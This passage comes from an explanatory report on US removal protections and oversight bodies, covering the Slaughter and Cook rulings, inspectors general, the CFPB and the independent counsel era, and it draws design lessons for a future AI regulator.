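- The cause must be substantial. Judges should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. They should ask whether it shows that the governor is unfit, or is an excuse to install someone more agreeable.
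- Courts can review the cause, and can keep the governor in office in the meantime if her case looks strong enough.

Roberts explained that without the second rule, any past misstep could serve as a pretext for firing a governor, and governors would have that in mind when they voted. The same reasoning applies to any regulator deciding whether to punish a powerful firm. Almost everyone has something in their past that a hostile official could dig up, so protection from firing is worth little if any accusation can override it.

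The third rule may matter most in practice. An official who is out of office for a year or two of a five-year term during litigation could be nearly as badly off as one who loses the case. Cook kept her seat during the ten months between her dismissal and the ruling. Slaughter also won in the lower courts, but the justices suspended the order reinstating her, and she was out of office well before they decided her case.

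Cook's victory is provisional because the justices did not decide whether the accusation was true or would justify firing her. Trump may try again if he gives her proper notice.

### Why only the Federal Reserve?

Roberts justified the different treatment on historical grounds. The First Bank of the United States, chartered by Congress in 1791, had directors who answered to private shareholders. At the Second Bank, chartered in 1816, the president appointed and could remove only five of the 25 directors. In his view, the Federal Reserve continues a tradition of keeping politicians away from monetary policy.

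Justice Clarence Thomas thinks the comparison between the Federal Reserve and the early banks is poor. The early banks regulated nobody and had no official role in setting monetary policy, whereas the Federal Reserve can fine a bank a million dollars a day for breaking its reporting rules. Under the test in *Slaughter*, the power to impose such a fine appears plainly executive.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. She also asked whether all of the Federal Reserve's regulatory powers are close enough to monetary policy to qualify, and whether other agencies might have their own historical claims. She objected to deciding the point because the administration had not contested it, so neither side had argued it. Sotomayor would have protected both agencies, but she also questioned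 the distinction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), she asked in her dissent why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule.

Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were the only members of both majorities, and neither fully answered these objections. Kavanaugh wrote that even temporary doubt about the Federal Reserve's status could cause turmoil in the American and world economies. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it does not explain why the constitutional rule should be different for nuclear safety, where political interference could also be disastrous.

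The economists' argument about credible commitment would have been a better principle for the exception. But it applies well beyond inflation, so it would have protected other regulators, possibly including one for AI. The Court kept the exception narrow by relying on history instead, and an AI regulator has no predecessor from 1791 that could bring it within the exception.

Congress probably cannot get round this by putting an AI regulator inside the Federal Reserve. Roberts wrote in a footnote that the Supreme Court was not suggesting Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

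### What the Court left open

The biggest open question is whether Congress can still restrict the firing of officials whom agency heads appoint, such as the chief of an enforcement division. Since 1886 the Court has allowed such restrictions for some of these officials, many of whom constitutional lawyers call inferior officers. The Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* casts doubt on this, because the president might now be able to dismiss such officials directly, and Congress might lose the power to set limits or procedures for firing them.

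If the old rule survives, Congress could write an AI law that let a protected career official, rather than the agency's head, decide whether to open an investigation. This would be useful but not fully secure, because a president could keep replacing the head until one of them found cause to fire the official.

The doubt extends to judges who work inside agencies and to ordinary civil servants. Gorsuch notes that the administration has already moved to remove the usual protection against dismissal from tens of thousands more posts by classifying them as jobs that influence policy.

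The ruling technically covers only the FTC. Similar provisions for dozens of other commissions, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, remain law, but few are likely to survive a challenge. The justices also postponed a decision on specialist courts such as the Tax Court. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that officials who want an exception may need to find a precedent from the founding era, as the Federal Reserve did.

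Gorsuch would go further and take powers away from the agencies. He wants the Court to stop Congress from giving them broad authority to write rules, and to send more disputes to ordinary judges and juries. If his colleagues follow him, the Court could strike down a law that simply tells a regulator to keep AI "safe", and Congress would have to specify much more of what developers must do.

### What Congress can still write

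Congress can no longer stop a president from firing the head of a body that punishes firms, but it can still make the body harder to misuse. The Congressional Research Service lists several ways to do so.

| Rule | What it blocks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum: a minimum number of members must take part | A president acting through one or two loyal members | Empty seats stop all decisions |
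| Supermajority vote | The president's party acting alone | A minority can block justified penalties |
| Senate confirmation | Nominees whom most senators distrust | Posts can stay vacant for long periods |
| Fixed procedures | Sudden or unexplained changes to the rules | Slower work, and more steps for firms to challenge in court |
| Narrower powers | Use of the body to reward friends and punish enemies | A weaker regulator even under a good head |

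Because a quorum rule can only stop a body from acting, it would hinder a president who wants to punish a company, but one who wants to leave companies alone could use it to shut down enforcement with a single dismissal. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions, needs three of its five members to decide a case. In January 2025 Trump fired one member, Gwynne Wilcox, leaving two, and the board could not decide cases for most of that year.

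Supermajority rules have the same weakness. On a five-member AI commission where the president's party holds three seats and any penalty needs four votes, at least one member from the other party has to agree. If the president fires both members from the other party, the result depends on how the law is worded. If it requires "four votes", the remaining three can't impose any penalty. If it requires "four-fifths of the members in office", they can impose any penalty they all support. The first wording guards better against persecution, but it makes paralysis more likely. Sotomayor points out that a president can also defeat rules on party balance by firing everyone from the other party, as happened at the FTC.

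One partial remedy is to require developers to get the commission's permission before releasing certain models. A commission without a quorum could not grant it, so the companies themselves would press the president to fill the seats. This would also delay harmless products and give the president a great deal of leverage over any company waiting for approval.

The Senate votes on whether to confirm regulators but, since *Myers*, has had no say in their removal. Senators can refuse to confirm a replacement they distrust. However, the president can often respond by naming an acting head, and a Senate controlled by the president's party might not refuse.

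Procedures work best against changes that a regulator has to announce. A regulator that wants to repeal a safety rule normally has to publish its plan, take comments and give reasons, and a court can strike down the repeal if the reasons are bad. These steps do little to stop a regulator from keeping the rule but no longer enforcing it. Roberts cites a 2023 ruling that lets the executive decide how aggressively to pursue lawbreakers.

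Congress can limit powers much more easily when it first grants them than it can later. It can pass a law by simple majority if the president will sign it. To take powers back from a president who vetoes the attempt, it needs two-thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. Gorsuch calls this a ratchet. Legislators therefore have good reason to be specific in the first AI statute, and to assume that a president they dislike will one day use it.

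### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau: protected money, exposed head

*Slaughter* left funding rules alone, so a legislator might hope that a secure budget could make up for a head who can be fired at will. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is already a test case for that idea. Congress created the bureau in 2010, after the financial crisis, to protect borrowers and savers. It gave the director a five-year term with removal only for cause, and let the bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court struck down the limit on removal in *Seila Law* in 2020, but upheld the funding arrangement in 2024 by seven votes to two.

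In February 2025 Trump fired Rohit Chopra, the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and made Russell Vought, the White House budget director, its acting head. By law the Federal Reserve gives the bureau the amount its director considers reasonably necessary, up to a cap. Vought requested no money for the next quarter, saying the bureau already had about $700 million, and told staff to stop nearly all their work.

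Larger cuts followed in April, when the bureau planned to halve its inspections of financial firms and sent dismissal notices to roughly 1,500 of its 1,700 employees. It had already dropped several lawsuits, including one that accused the bank Capital One of cheating savers out of more than $2 billion in interest.

The funding was also less secure than it looked in other ways. In July 2025 Congress used an ordinary law to cut the cap from 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses to 6.5%. In November the Justice Department argued that the Federal Reserve could not pay the bureau, because the money had to come from the Federal Reserve's earnings and it had been running at a loss. Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected that argument at the end of December, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million.

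The employees' union and other groups had sued over the cuts, and in March 2025 Jackson ordered the bureau's leaders to stop dismantling it. A three-judge appeals panel overturned her order in August by two votes to one. In December the full appeals court set the panel's decision aside and scheduled a new hearing for February 2026. This kept the ban on mass layoffs in force in the meantime.

Independent funding protects a regulator from a legislature that wants to withhold its money, but it does little if the regulator's own director doesn't want the money. An AI statute could improve on this by providing a fixed sum without requiring a request, although a hostile director could still leave it unspent. Specific duties may help more. Jackson had something definite to enforce because the law requires the bureau to do certain things, such as collect and answer consumers' complaints. A statute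 that required a set number of inspections of AI developers each year would also give a court something definite to enforce.

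## US inspectors general

Inspectors general are auditors whom Congress has placed in more than 70 US federal departments and agencies to look for waste, fraud and misconduct. They can investigate a cabinet secretary's department and publish what they find, but they can't punish anyone. The president can fire the inspectors in the large departments, and their main protection is a rule requiring advance notice to Congress. Their record therefore shows how much officials can achieve through publicity without stronger protection from being fired. This matters more now that *Slaughter* has probably ended the rule that the heads of most regulators can be removed only for cause.

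### An auditor inside the agency

The Inspector General Act of 1978 originally covered 12 departments and agencies. Inspectors audit how an agency spends its money and runs its programmes, and investigate suspected wrongdoing by staff, contractors and people who receive benefits. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, lists their main powers in *Inspectors General* (2018). Inspectors can read the agency's records, demand documents by subpoena, hire their own staff and take confidential complaints from employees. An inspector who finds a crime refers it to the Justice Department. For anything else, the inspector recommends a change and relies on the agency head, Congress or the press to push for it.

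The agency head formally supervises the inspector, but the inspector also reports to Congress. According to GAO's *Inspectors General* (2020), each inspector writes a report twice a year, and the agency head must pass it to Congress within 30 days. The head can add comments but can't change the text. The head also can't stop an audit or investigation, apart from limited exceptions for matters such as national security.

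The other rules on independence are a mixture of strong and weak:

- **Appointment:** The president nominates the inspectors of the large departments and the Senate confirms them. Since 1988, the heads of many smaller agencies have appointed their own. The law requires both to choose on integrity and professional ability, without regard to party.
- **Term:** There is no fixed term.
- **Funding:** Congress votes the money. The president's budget must show how much each inspector originally asked for, so that legislators can see any cut.
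- **Removal:** The president, or the agency head at the smaller agencies, can remove an inspector for any reason after notifying Congress.

Inspectors general can still depend on what managers choose to reveal, although working inside the agency should reduce that dependence. In August 2014, 47 of the 72 inspectors general signed a letter to Congress complaining that agencies had refused, delayed or restricted their access to documents.

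### Notice instead of cause

The Inspector General Act of 1978 required the president to tell Congress why he had removed an inspector general. A 2008 amendment required him to give his reasons at least 30 days before the removal. The delay gives legislators time to object and makes it harder to remove an inspector general quietly.

The legal scholar Anne Joseph O'Connell judged in *Watchdogs at large* (Brookings, 2020) that these duties had "little bite". Presidents had learned to announce a removal and then put the inspector on leave for the 30 days. In spring 2020, Donald Trump fired Michael Atkinson, the intelligence agencies' inspector, who had handled the whistleblower complaint that featured in Trump's first impeachment. He then fired Steve Linick at the State Department and temporarily gave the job to a political appointee from the same department. He told Congress only that he no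 longer had full confidence in the two men.

Charles Grassley, a Republican senator, thought this was inadequate and proposed a stricter rule. Since 2022 the president has had to give Congress a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for removing an inspector general. The 2022 amendments also require an acting inspector general, who fills a vacancy temporarily, to have significant experience in an inspector general's office, which critics said Linick's replacement lacked.

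Congress could have gone further and required cause for removal, as the House proposed in 2020. O'Connell pointed out that the House bill set no terms, so inspectors already in office could have stayed for life, but also that fixed-term posts tend to stay vacant longer. An earlier panel of inspectors and their supporters had mostly opposed such protection, fearing that it would isolate inspectors from the agencies whose cooperation they need.

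### Measuring an inspector's independence

*The De Facto Independence of Federal Offices of Inspector General* (Kempf and Cabrera, 2019) uses 21 half-yearly reports from each of 54 offices to count the audits they completed and the investigations they closed between April 2005 and September 2015. If the legal protections insulate inspectors from politics, their output should not change much when a new president or agency head arrives, or when control of Congress changes.

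Offices with inspectors appointed by the president produced more than those with inspectors appointed by the agency head. This gives some support to the idea that inspectors should not owe their jobs to the person they inspect. But presidents appoint inspectors at large agencies like the Defense Department, while agency heads appoint them at small ones like the National Endowment for the Arts, so the effect of the appointment method is hard to separate from the effect of the agency.

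Output also varied by president, and audits followed a different pattern from investigations. Kempf and Cabrera do not suggest that anyone interfered improperly. A new president changes what agencies do, and therefore what their inspectors need to examine.

A second study, Hudak and Wallack's *Political appointees as barriers to government efficiency and effectiveness* (2016), divided the money each office recovered in a year by the office's budget. Between 2004 and 2014, the Social Security Administration's inspector general recovered almost 40 dollars for each dollar spent, and Homeland Security's recovered about 80 cents. Agencies with more political appointees had lower returns. The link was strongest for Senate-confirmed appointees, who tend to be closest to the president. Hudak and Wallack think such appointees obstruct inspectors to protect the administration.

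The comparison is weak evidence for that claim, though the claim may be true. The Social Security Administration has few political appointees and pays out enormous sums in benefits, so an inspector there has many mistaken payments to recover. The State Department has many appointees and pays out far less in benefits. The same pattern could appear even if no appointee had ever obstructed an inspector.

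Hudak and Wallack also expected small offices to be easier to obstruct. But when they sorted offices by number of staff, the negative correlation between returns and Senate-confirmed appointees was stronger in large offices (−0.40) than in small ones (−0.22). When they instead sorted offices by staff relative to the size of the agency, the link was more than four times as strong in understaffed offices. The second measure is more sensible, since 200 auditors are plenty for a small agency but very few for the Pentagon. However, trying a second measure after the first has failed makes a chance result more likely.

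GAO's 2018 report on acting inspectors found that 53 of 64 offices had at least one vacancy between 2007 and 2016. GAO surveyed 52 permanent inspectors, nine acting ones and a sample of staff who had worked under acting inspectors. Almost all the acting inspectors said their temporary status had no effect on how they planned and carried out their work. Between 49% and 69% of staff agreed, depending on the question, while 8% to 24% saw harm. Most permanent inspectors thought acting inspectors looked less independent, especially when applying for the permanent job, but were not inherently less independent.

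These answers are only partly reassuring, because acting inspectors were rating themselves. Charles Edwards, who was acting inspector general at Homeland Security while seeking the permanent post, would probably not have admitted to a problem. A Senate subcommittee found in 2014 that he had edited or delayed reports to accommodate department officials, some of whom were his friends.

Counts of audits, closed cases and recovered dollars can show whether an inspector general's office is still working, and a sudden drop after a new appointment would be a warning sign. But an office could close a hundred cases of minor benefit fraud and never investigate a contractor the secretary favours, so these counts can't show whether the inspector is avoiding powerful people. To judge independence, a researcher would need to know which subjects the inspector chose, which investigations the inspector dropped,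 and whom each could have embarrassed.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, five days into his second term, Trump fired 17 inspectors general. They included all but two of those in the cabinet departments, according to an Associated Press report carried by AccessWDUN (2025). Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". Their agencies then shut them out of their computers and offices. Congress had not received the required 30 days' notice or any case-specific reasons.

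The White House called the inspectors "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" and accused them of turning the justice system against their political enemies. Its budget office later gave the news site MeriTalk two examples of work it considered misleading. One was the Pentagon inspector's account of when the National Guard deployed during the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, which a House investigation said was wrong. The other was a 2019 report by the Justice Department's inspector, which found no evidence that political bias had influenced the start of the investigation into Trump's 2016 campaign and Russia.

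The first complaint, if true, could justify dismissing an inspector. The second is mostly an objection to the report's conclusions. Neither explains why so many inspectors had to be removed at once. The president could also have presented evidence of bias in the reasons the law required him to give Congress for each removal, but he did not.

Eight of the inspectors sued. Judge Ana Reyes ruled on 24 September 2025 that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to give them their jobs back, as reported in Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*. To be reinstated, they had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not put right. They had lost only 30 days in office under the statute, and she did not think that was enough. If she had reinstated them, Trump could have sent Congress a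 proper notice and removed them again a month later.

Reyes put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, she told both sides on 20 July 2026 to prepare for summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial. Eighteen months after the emails, the inspectors had won no remedy. Their main remaining claim is for back pay. If a court measures their loss as the missing 30 days, each might receive about a month's salary, paid by taxpayers.

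A notice rule like this can only delay a removal, and only if a court will enforce the delay. Without enforcement, a president can ignore the rule and remove the inspector the same day, risking a small bill much later. Obeying it means waiting a month and possibly facing awkward questions from Congress. Lisa Cook was much better protected at the Federal Reserve, because a court could keep her in office during her case.

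Congress could improve the rule by specifying a remedy for violations. For example, an AI statute could void any removal without valid notice and let the inspector keep full access to the agency until 30 days after Congress receives such notice. An inspector could use that month to finish a report or warn legislators about an investigation that a successor might drop. A court might still strike down these protections. The administration argues that limits on removing inspectors infringe the president's constitutional powers, and Reyes has not yet decided that question.

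### Withholding money that Congress had voted

The next target was the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which Congress created in 2008 to support the separate offices. The council trains their staff, organizes peer reviews, hosts many of their websites and handles complaints about inspectors general.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) could block the council's money because federal agencies can't spend funds until OMB releases them. This step, called apportionment, exists to stop agencies from running out of money before the end of the year. In late September 2025, OMB decided not to release the council's funds for the financial year beginning on 1 October. An OMB spokesperson told MeriTalk that inspectors had become "corrupt" and "partisan", and that in some cases they had "lied to the public". The council prepared to furlough 25 employees,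 and 28 inspectors' websites went offline. Losing the websites was serious because inspectors' only real power is to publish what they find.

Grassley and Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate's spending committee, protested at once. In a letter published by Grassley's office (2025), they said that Congress had already provided the money, so any harm would be "solely due to OMB's decision". OMB partly gave way on 18 November, releasing $4,287,000, enough to last until the government's temporary funding law expired on 30 January 2026. It also said it would review the council's activities, as The Maine Wire (2025) reported. The watchdog group CREW (2025) went to court in December, accusing the administration of trying to close the council by cutting off its funds. The council was still operating in September 2026.

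Most of this money did not come from a direct appropriation. In CIGIE's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, the council asked for a budget of $22.5 million, of which only $1.85 million would be a direct appropriation. Nearly all the rest would come from charges on its member offices and training fees. OMB's (2025) official record of the November release describes the money as collections and carried-over funds. A body with its own income can therefore still lose access to it if the White House has to approve its spending. Russell Vought had stopped the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's money as its acting head, but his authority as OMB's director was enough to stop the council's.

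Other agencies have also been kept from spending their funds. Protect Democracy's *Apportionment Abuses Scorecard* (2026), by an advocacy group critical of the administration, counts 167 apportionments over the past year that placed funds where agencies could not spend them. It also reports late releases of funds for 164 appropriations. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, has proposed taking inspectors' funding out of OMB's control. An AI regulator funded by fees from developers would need the same exemption, because otherwise the White House could stop its work without asking Congress to cut its budget.

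In July 2026 a House committee approved a bill to abolish the council and give its duties to OMB, though by late September the full House had not scheduled a vote, according to American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026). Supporters have a reasonable complaint about the council, which GAO found often missed requirements when it investigated misconduct allegations against inspectors, as Newhouse (2026) reports in *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*. Giving the council's duties to OMB is much harder to defend, because inspectors sometimes investigate how their agencies carry out OMB's decisions, and OMB would set their priorities and settle disputes over who investigates what. Fifteen former inspectors who had served under presidents of both parties opposed the bill in a letter published by POGO (2026).

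### Empty posts and new inspectors

When Trump took office in 2025, 32% of the inspector general posts that need Senate confirmation were vacant. By the spring of 2026, over 70% were vacant, according to *Weakening the watchdogs*, Piper's analysis for the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies the federal workforce. The average cabinet department's inspector general office lost 10% of its staff in the administration's first year, and the Treasury's lost 30%.

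The offices lost staff even though Congress had not cut their funding on average. The administration could offer staff money to leave, lay people off or not replace those who left. For 2027 it has asked Congress for 12% less than the offices received in 2024, with cuts of 28% at Justice and Interior. It wants much smaller cuts at Defense and at Health and Human Services, where the Senate had recently confirmed Trump's nominees for inspector general. Two departments are too few to show whether the administration is rewarding friendly inspectors.

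Vacancies also leave more offices under acting inspectors, whom the president can replace with someone from another inspector's office. By September 2025 Trump had done this at three offices. One was at the Education Department, where the acting inspector, René Rocque, had told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation into the effects of staff cuts. The 1978 Act created the channel to Congress for this kind of complaint. The timing looks bad, but it does not prove that the complaint caused the replacement.

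By August 2026 the administration had begun to fill more of the posts. Broadwater (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission* that Trump was installing allies. One new inspector general, a former Republican congressman, had spent weeks praising the president and attacking Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California. Another had singled out Letitia James, New York's attorney general and a frequent target of Trump's, while the administration was withholding money from her state. Broadwater found that the new inspectors general were pursuing alleged fraud in the states instead of scrutinizing their own agencies.

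States spend a great deal of federal money, and auditing how they use it is a proper part of an inspector general's job. It becomes a problem when an inspector general chooses which states to audit based on party and doesn't investigate their own agency. An inspector general who did this could still complete many audits and recover a lot of money, and so would look productive in both statistical studies.

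The Inspector General Act's ban on considering party when choosing an inspector has done little to prevent partisan appointments. In practice, the Senate has to enforce the ban by rejecting nominees. In 2025 the Senate confirmed Cheryl Mason as inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs, where she had been a senior adviser to the secretary.

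## The US independent counsel, 1978 to 1999

From 1978 to 1999, US judges could appoint a lawyer, called an independent counsel, to investigate suspected crimes by the president or other senior officials. Independent counsels had much stronger powers and protection than inspectors general, since they could bring charges and were very hard to fire. No attorney general ever removed one, but Congress let the law expire because neither party wanted to renew it.

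### The firing of Archibald Cox

In 1973, evidence was growing that Richard Nixon's aides had covered up their links to a burglary at the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. Elliot Richardson, Nixon's nominee for attorney general, promised the Senate an independent prosecutor and appointed Archibald Cox, a Harvard law professor. A Justice Department regulation allowed Cox's removal only for "extraordinary improprieties".

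Cox demanded recordings of Nixon's conversations. On 20 October 1973, Nixon ordered Richardson to fire him. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused and lost his job. The department's third-ranking official, Robert Bork, then fired Cox, who never got his job back. A federal judge ruled in November 1973 that the firing was illegal, though the court later set the ruling aside, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Special Counsel Investigations* (2019).

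The public outcry protected the investigation better than the regulation had. Nixon had to accept a new special prosecutor, the House began impeachment proceedings, and he resigned in August 1974. Congress did not want to depend on public outcry again, so in the Ethics in Government Act of 1978 it let judges choose the prosecutor. It also put the limit on removing the prosecutor into a statute, which an administration cannot rewrite on its own.

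### How the law worked

The process began when the attorney general received specific, credible information that a senior official might have committed a federal crime. The law covered the president, the vice-president, the cabinet, and senior White House and campaign officials, among others. The attorney general had 90 days to look into the matter but could not use subpoenas or a grand jury. Unless this inquiry showed that no further investigation was needed, the attorney general had to ask a special court to appoint an independent counsel.

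The Chief Justice picked the court's three judges for two-year terms. The judges chose the counsel, who could not be a current or recent federal official, and defined what the counsel could investigate. Within those limits the counsel had all the Justice Department's powers, and the department had to suspend its own work on the matter.

Only the attorney general could remove the counsel, and only for "good cause" or incapacity. A dismissed counsel could sue, and the law expressly allowed a court to order reinstatement.

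The Justice Department had to pay the counsel's costs, and the office had no set budget or end date. It closed when the counsel declared the work finished or the judges found it substantially complete. From 1994, the judges had to consider closing it after two years or $2 million of spending, whichever came later, and every year after that. The law itself expired after five years unless Congress renewed it.

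### *Morrison v. Olson*

In 1985 a House committee report suggested that Theodore Olson, a former assistant attorney general, had misled Congress about documents the government was withholding, and accused two of his colleagues of obstruction. Justice Department lawyers advised seeking an independent counsel for all three, but the attorney general, Edwin Meese, requested one only for Olson. The counsel, Alexia Morrison, wanted to add the other two, but the judges told her that Meese's refusal was final. She still investigated whether Olson had conspired with them, and when she issued subpoenas, all three men challenged the independent counsel law.

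The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the independent counsel law 7–1 in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), with Antonin Scalia dissenting. The Constitution lets judges appoint only "inferior" officers. Chief Justice William Rehnquist held that Alexia Morrison, the independent counsel, was an inferior officer because the attorney general could remove her and because her duties, jurisdiction and tenure were limited. He acknowledged that her appointment had no time limit, but he considered it temporary because it would end when she finished her one task.

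Rehnquist also accepted that prosecution is executive work. He asked whether the limit on removal stopped the president from doing his constitutional duty, and concluded that it did not, because the attorney general could still fire a counsel for misconduct and no counsel could be appointed without the attorney general's request. *Slaughter* has since left this reasoning in doubt.

Scalia argued that the Constitution gives the president all of the executive power, including control of every prosecution. His argument about incentives is more useful to someone designing an oversight body. An ordinary prosecutor has too many cases and must drop the weak ones. An independent counsel has one target, a staff who joined to investigate that target, and no other cases to show how trivial an offence is. Scalia quoted a 1940 speech by Robert Jackson, then attorney general, who warned that a prosecutor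 could find "at least a technical violation" by almost anyone. If a counsel abused this power, voters could not punish anyone for it, because the judges who appointed the counsel serve for life.

He also thought the attorney general's power to refuse a request was weak in practice. The House committee's report on Olson's department ran to 3,000 pages, and refusing the committee's request would have looked like a cover-up.

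Morrison herself closed the case without charges in March 1989, after an investigation that lasted almost three years and cost $2.1 million, so she did not behave as Scalia had feared a counsel might.

### Lawrence Walsh and Iran-Contra

In December 1986 the judges appointed Lawrence Walsh, a Republican and former federal judge, to investigate officials in Ronald Reagan's administration. The officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and diverted profits to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Walsh's inquiry lasted until August 1993 and cost $47.9 million.

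The results come from the Congressional Research Service's *Independent Counsels Appointed Under the Ethics in Government Act of 1978*. Walsh charged 14 people. Seven pleaded guilty and juries convicted four more, but most of the important convictions did not last:

- Appeals courts overturned the convictions of John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, and one of the three against Oliver North, a member of his staff. Congress had given both men immunity in exchange for testimony, and that testimony might have influenced the trials. Walsh dropped North's other two charges.
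- The case against Joseph Fernandez, a CIA station chief, collapsed when the agency refused to release secret documents that he needed for his defence.
- On 24 December 1992, President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people. Four had pleaded guilty or been convicted, and the other two, including the former defence secretary Caspar Weinberger, were awaiting trial.

The five convictions that survived were those of a fundraiser, a businessman, the head of a public relations firm, a retired general and a former CIA agent. No one who had been in government during the affair was left with a conviction.

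Bush had been vice-president during the Iran-Contra affair. Four days before the 1992 election, Walsh obtained a new indictment of Weinberger that quoted a note contradicting Bush's account of his own role. Many Republicans believed Walsh was trying to sway the vote. Bush lost the election and issued the pardons seven weeks later.

Walsh's protection from dismissal did not prevent any of this. The CIA's refusal is the most worrying part for AI oversight, because a government department that uses a model for classified work might be able to block a case against the developer by withholding evidence.

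### Kenneth Starr and Whitewater

Having judges choose the prosecutor did not end the suspicion of bias in the Whitewater investigation. Bill and Hillary Clinton had invested in Whitewater, an Arkansas land development, with James McDougal, whose savings bank later failed. The independent counsel law had lapsed in 1992, so in January 1994 Attorney General Janet Reno appointed her own investigator, Robert Fiske. Congress then revived the law, and in August the judges replaced Fiske with Kenneth Starr, who had been a senior lawyer in Bush's Justice Department. Weeks earlier, the judge who led the panel had lunched with two Republican senators, one of them a vocal critic of Fiske. The judge said they had not discussed the appointment.

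The inquiry then took on one new subject after another.

| Added | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 1994 | Whitewater and the failed bank | 14 guilty pleas and three convictions, but too little evidence to charge the Clintons |
| March 1996 | Firing of the White House travel office staff | No charges |
| June 1996 | White House use of confidential FBI files | No crime found |
| October 1996 | Whether a White House lawyer had lied to Congress | No credible evidence that he had |
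| January 1998 | Whether anyone had obstructed a lawsuit against Clinton by Paula Jones, including over his relationship with Monica Lewinsky, a former White House aide | One trial, which ended with a hung jury; Clinton's impeachment and Senate acquittal |

The Whitewater inquiry found serious crimes. Starr won convictions against McDougal and the sitting governor of Arkansas, and a former senior Justice Department official pleaded guilty. All the convictions came from the original subject or matters that grew out of it, rather than from the four subjects added later. The last of those subjects still had consequences for Clinton, who in January 2001 admitted giving misleading answers under oath and accepted a five-year suspension of his law licence and a $25,000 fine.

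Starr could not expand the inquiry on his own. Reno, whom Clinton had appointed, asked the judges to add the travel office matter in 1996 and later backed Starr's request to investigate the Lewinsky matter. Refusing to do either would have looked like protecting her boss, the pressure Scalia had described. By September 2005 Starr and his successors had spent $73.6 million, and Fiske had spent $6.1 million before them.

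### Twenty investigations

The Congressional Research Service counted 20 investigations under the law, which cost about $228.7 million in total. Twelve ended without charges and eight produced at least one indictment. Only two of the officials who were the main targets were finally convicted. Michael Deaver, a former Reagan aide, received a suspended sentence and a $100,000 fine for perjury. Henry Cisneros, Clinton's housing secretary, admitted a misdemeanour and paid $10,000, and Clinton later pardoned him.

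A credible prosecutor who clears an innocent official has done something useful, so these figures do not show that the law failed. But some of the cases were probably too minor for an independent counsel. The first two counsels investigated whether aides to President Jimmy Carter had used cocaine, and neither found enough evidence for a charge. An ordinary prosecutor with a full caseload might never have pursued those allegations.

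The Cisneros case shows how long and expensive an investigation could become without an end date. Cisneros pleaded guilty in September 1999 to a charge that grew out of false statements in his FBI background check. In June 2001 the judges declined to close the counsel's office. The public did not see the final report until January 2006, more than ten years after the counsel's appointment. By then the investigation had cost $24.4 million.

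### Why Congress let the law lapse

By 1999 both parties had suffered from the law, Republicans through Walsh's investigation and Democrats through investigations of Clinton and five of his cabinet secretaries. One of the secretaries, Mike Espy, was tried over gifts from companies that his agriculture department regulated. The inquiry cost $25 million, and a jury acquitted him on every count. The Justice Department opposed renewing the law, and Starr himself told senators that it should end. It expired on 30 June 1999, four months after the Senate acquitted Clinton.

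Scalia had predicted that the law would last because a Congress hostile to the president would enjoy having it, and a friendly one would not dare repeal something called the Ethics in Government Act. But the law had a five-year limit, so members could let it expire without having to vote against an ethics law.

A similar clause in an AI statute would give legislators a chance to correct their mistakes. It would also let the companies get rid of their regulator by blocking a single renewal vote.

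### Special counsels and the return of control

In 1999 the Justice Department replaced the law with regulations for "special counsels". The department wrote then that "ultimate responsibility" would stay with the attorney general, as it later told a court (Department of Justice, 2024).

| Question | Independent counsel | Special counsel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the counsel? | Three judges, at the attorney general's request | The attorney general |
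| Who sets the scope? | The judges | The attorney general |
| Who controls the money? | Nobody sets a budget | The attorney general reviews the budget each year |
| Who can block a charge? | Nobody in the executive | The attorney general, who must tell Congress |
| Who can remove the counsel? | The attorney general, for good cause, with review in court | The attorney general, for good cause, with no right to sue in the rules |
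| Who receives the final report? | The judges | The attorney general, in confidence |

Cox had the same kind of protection, a regulation that the department could rewrite. At least one federal court has held that nobody can enforce the 1999 rules in court.

The first special counsel, the former senator John Danforth, cleared federal agents of wrongdoing in the deadly 1993 siege at Waco, Texas. Robert Mueller's inquiry into Russian interference in the 2016 election was a harder test. According to Mueller's report, in June 2017 Donald Trump told the White House counsel, Don McGahn, to have Mueller removed, and McGahn refused. Mueller finished in 22 months, spent about $32 million and charged 34 people.

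Mueller's mandate also grew, but with written approval. Paul Manafort, Trump's former campaign chairman, challenged charges over his work for Ukrainian politicians, arguing that they had nothing to do with the election. Judges rejected the challenge, relying partly on a confidential memo in which the acting attorney general for the case had authorised Mueller to investigate that work.

The attorney general also controlled the release of a special counsel's findings. William Barr published a four-page summary of Mueller's report weeks before he released the redacted version, and Mueller complained that the summary did not fully capture the report's substance. Trump later pardoned Manafort and several others whom Mueller had prosecuted. Joe Biden pardoned his son Hunter in December 2024, after another special counsel had won convictions against him.

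### Jack Smith

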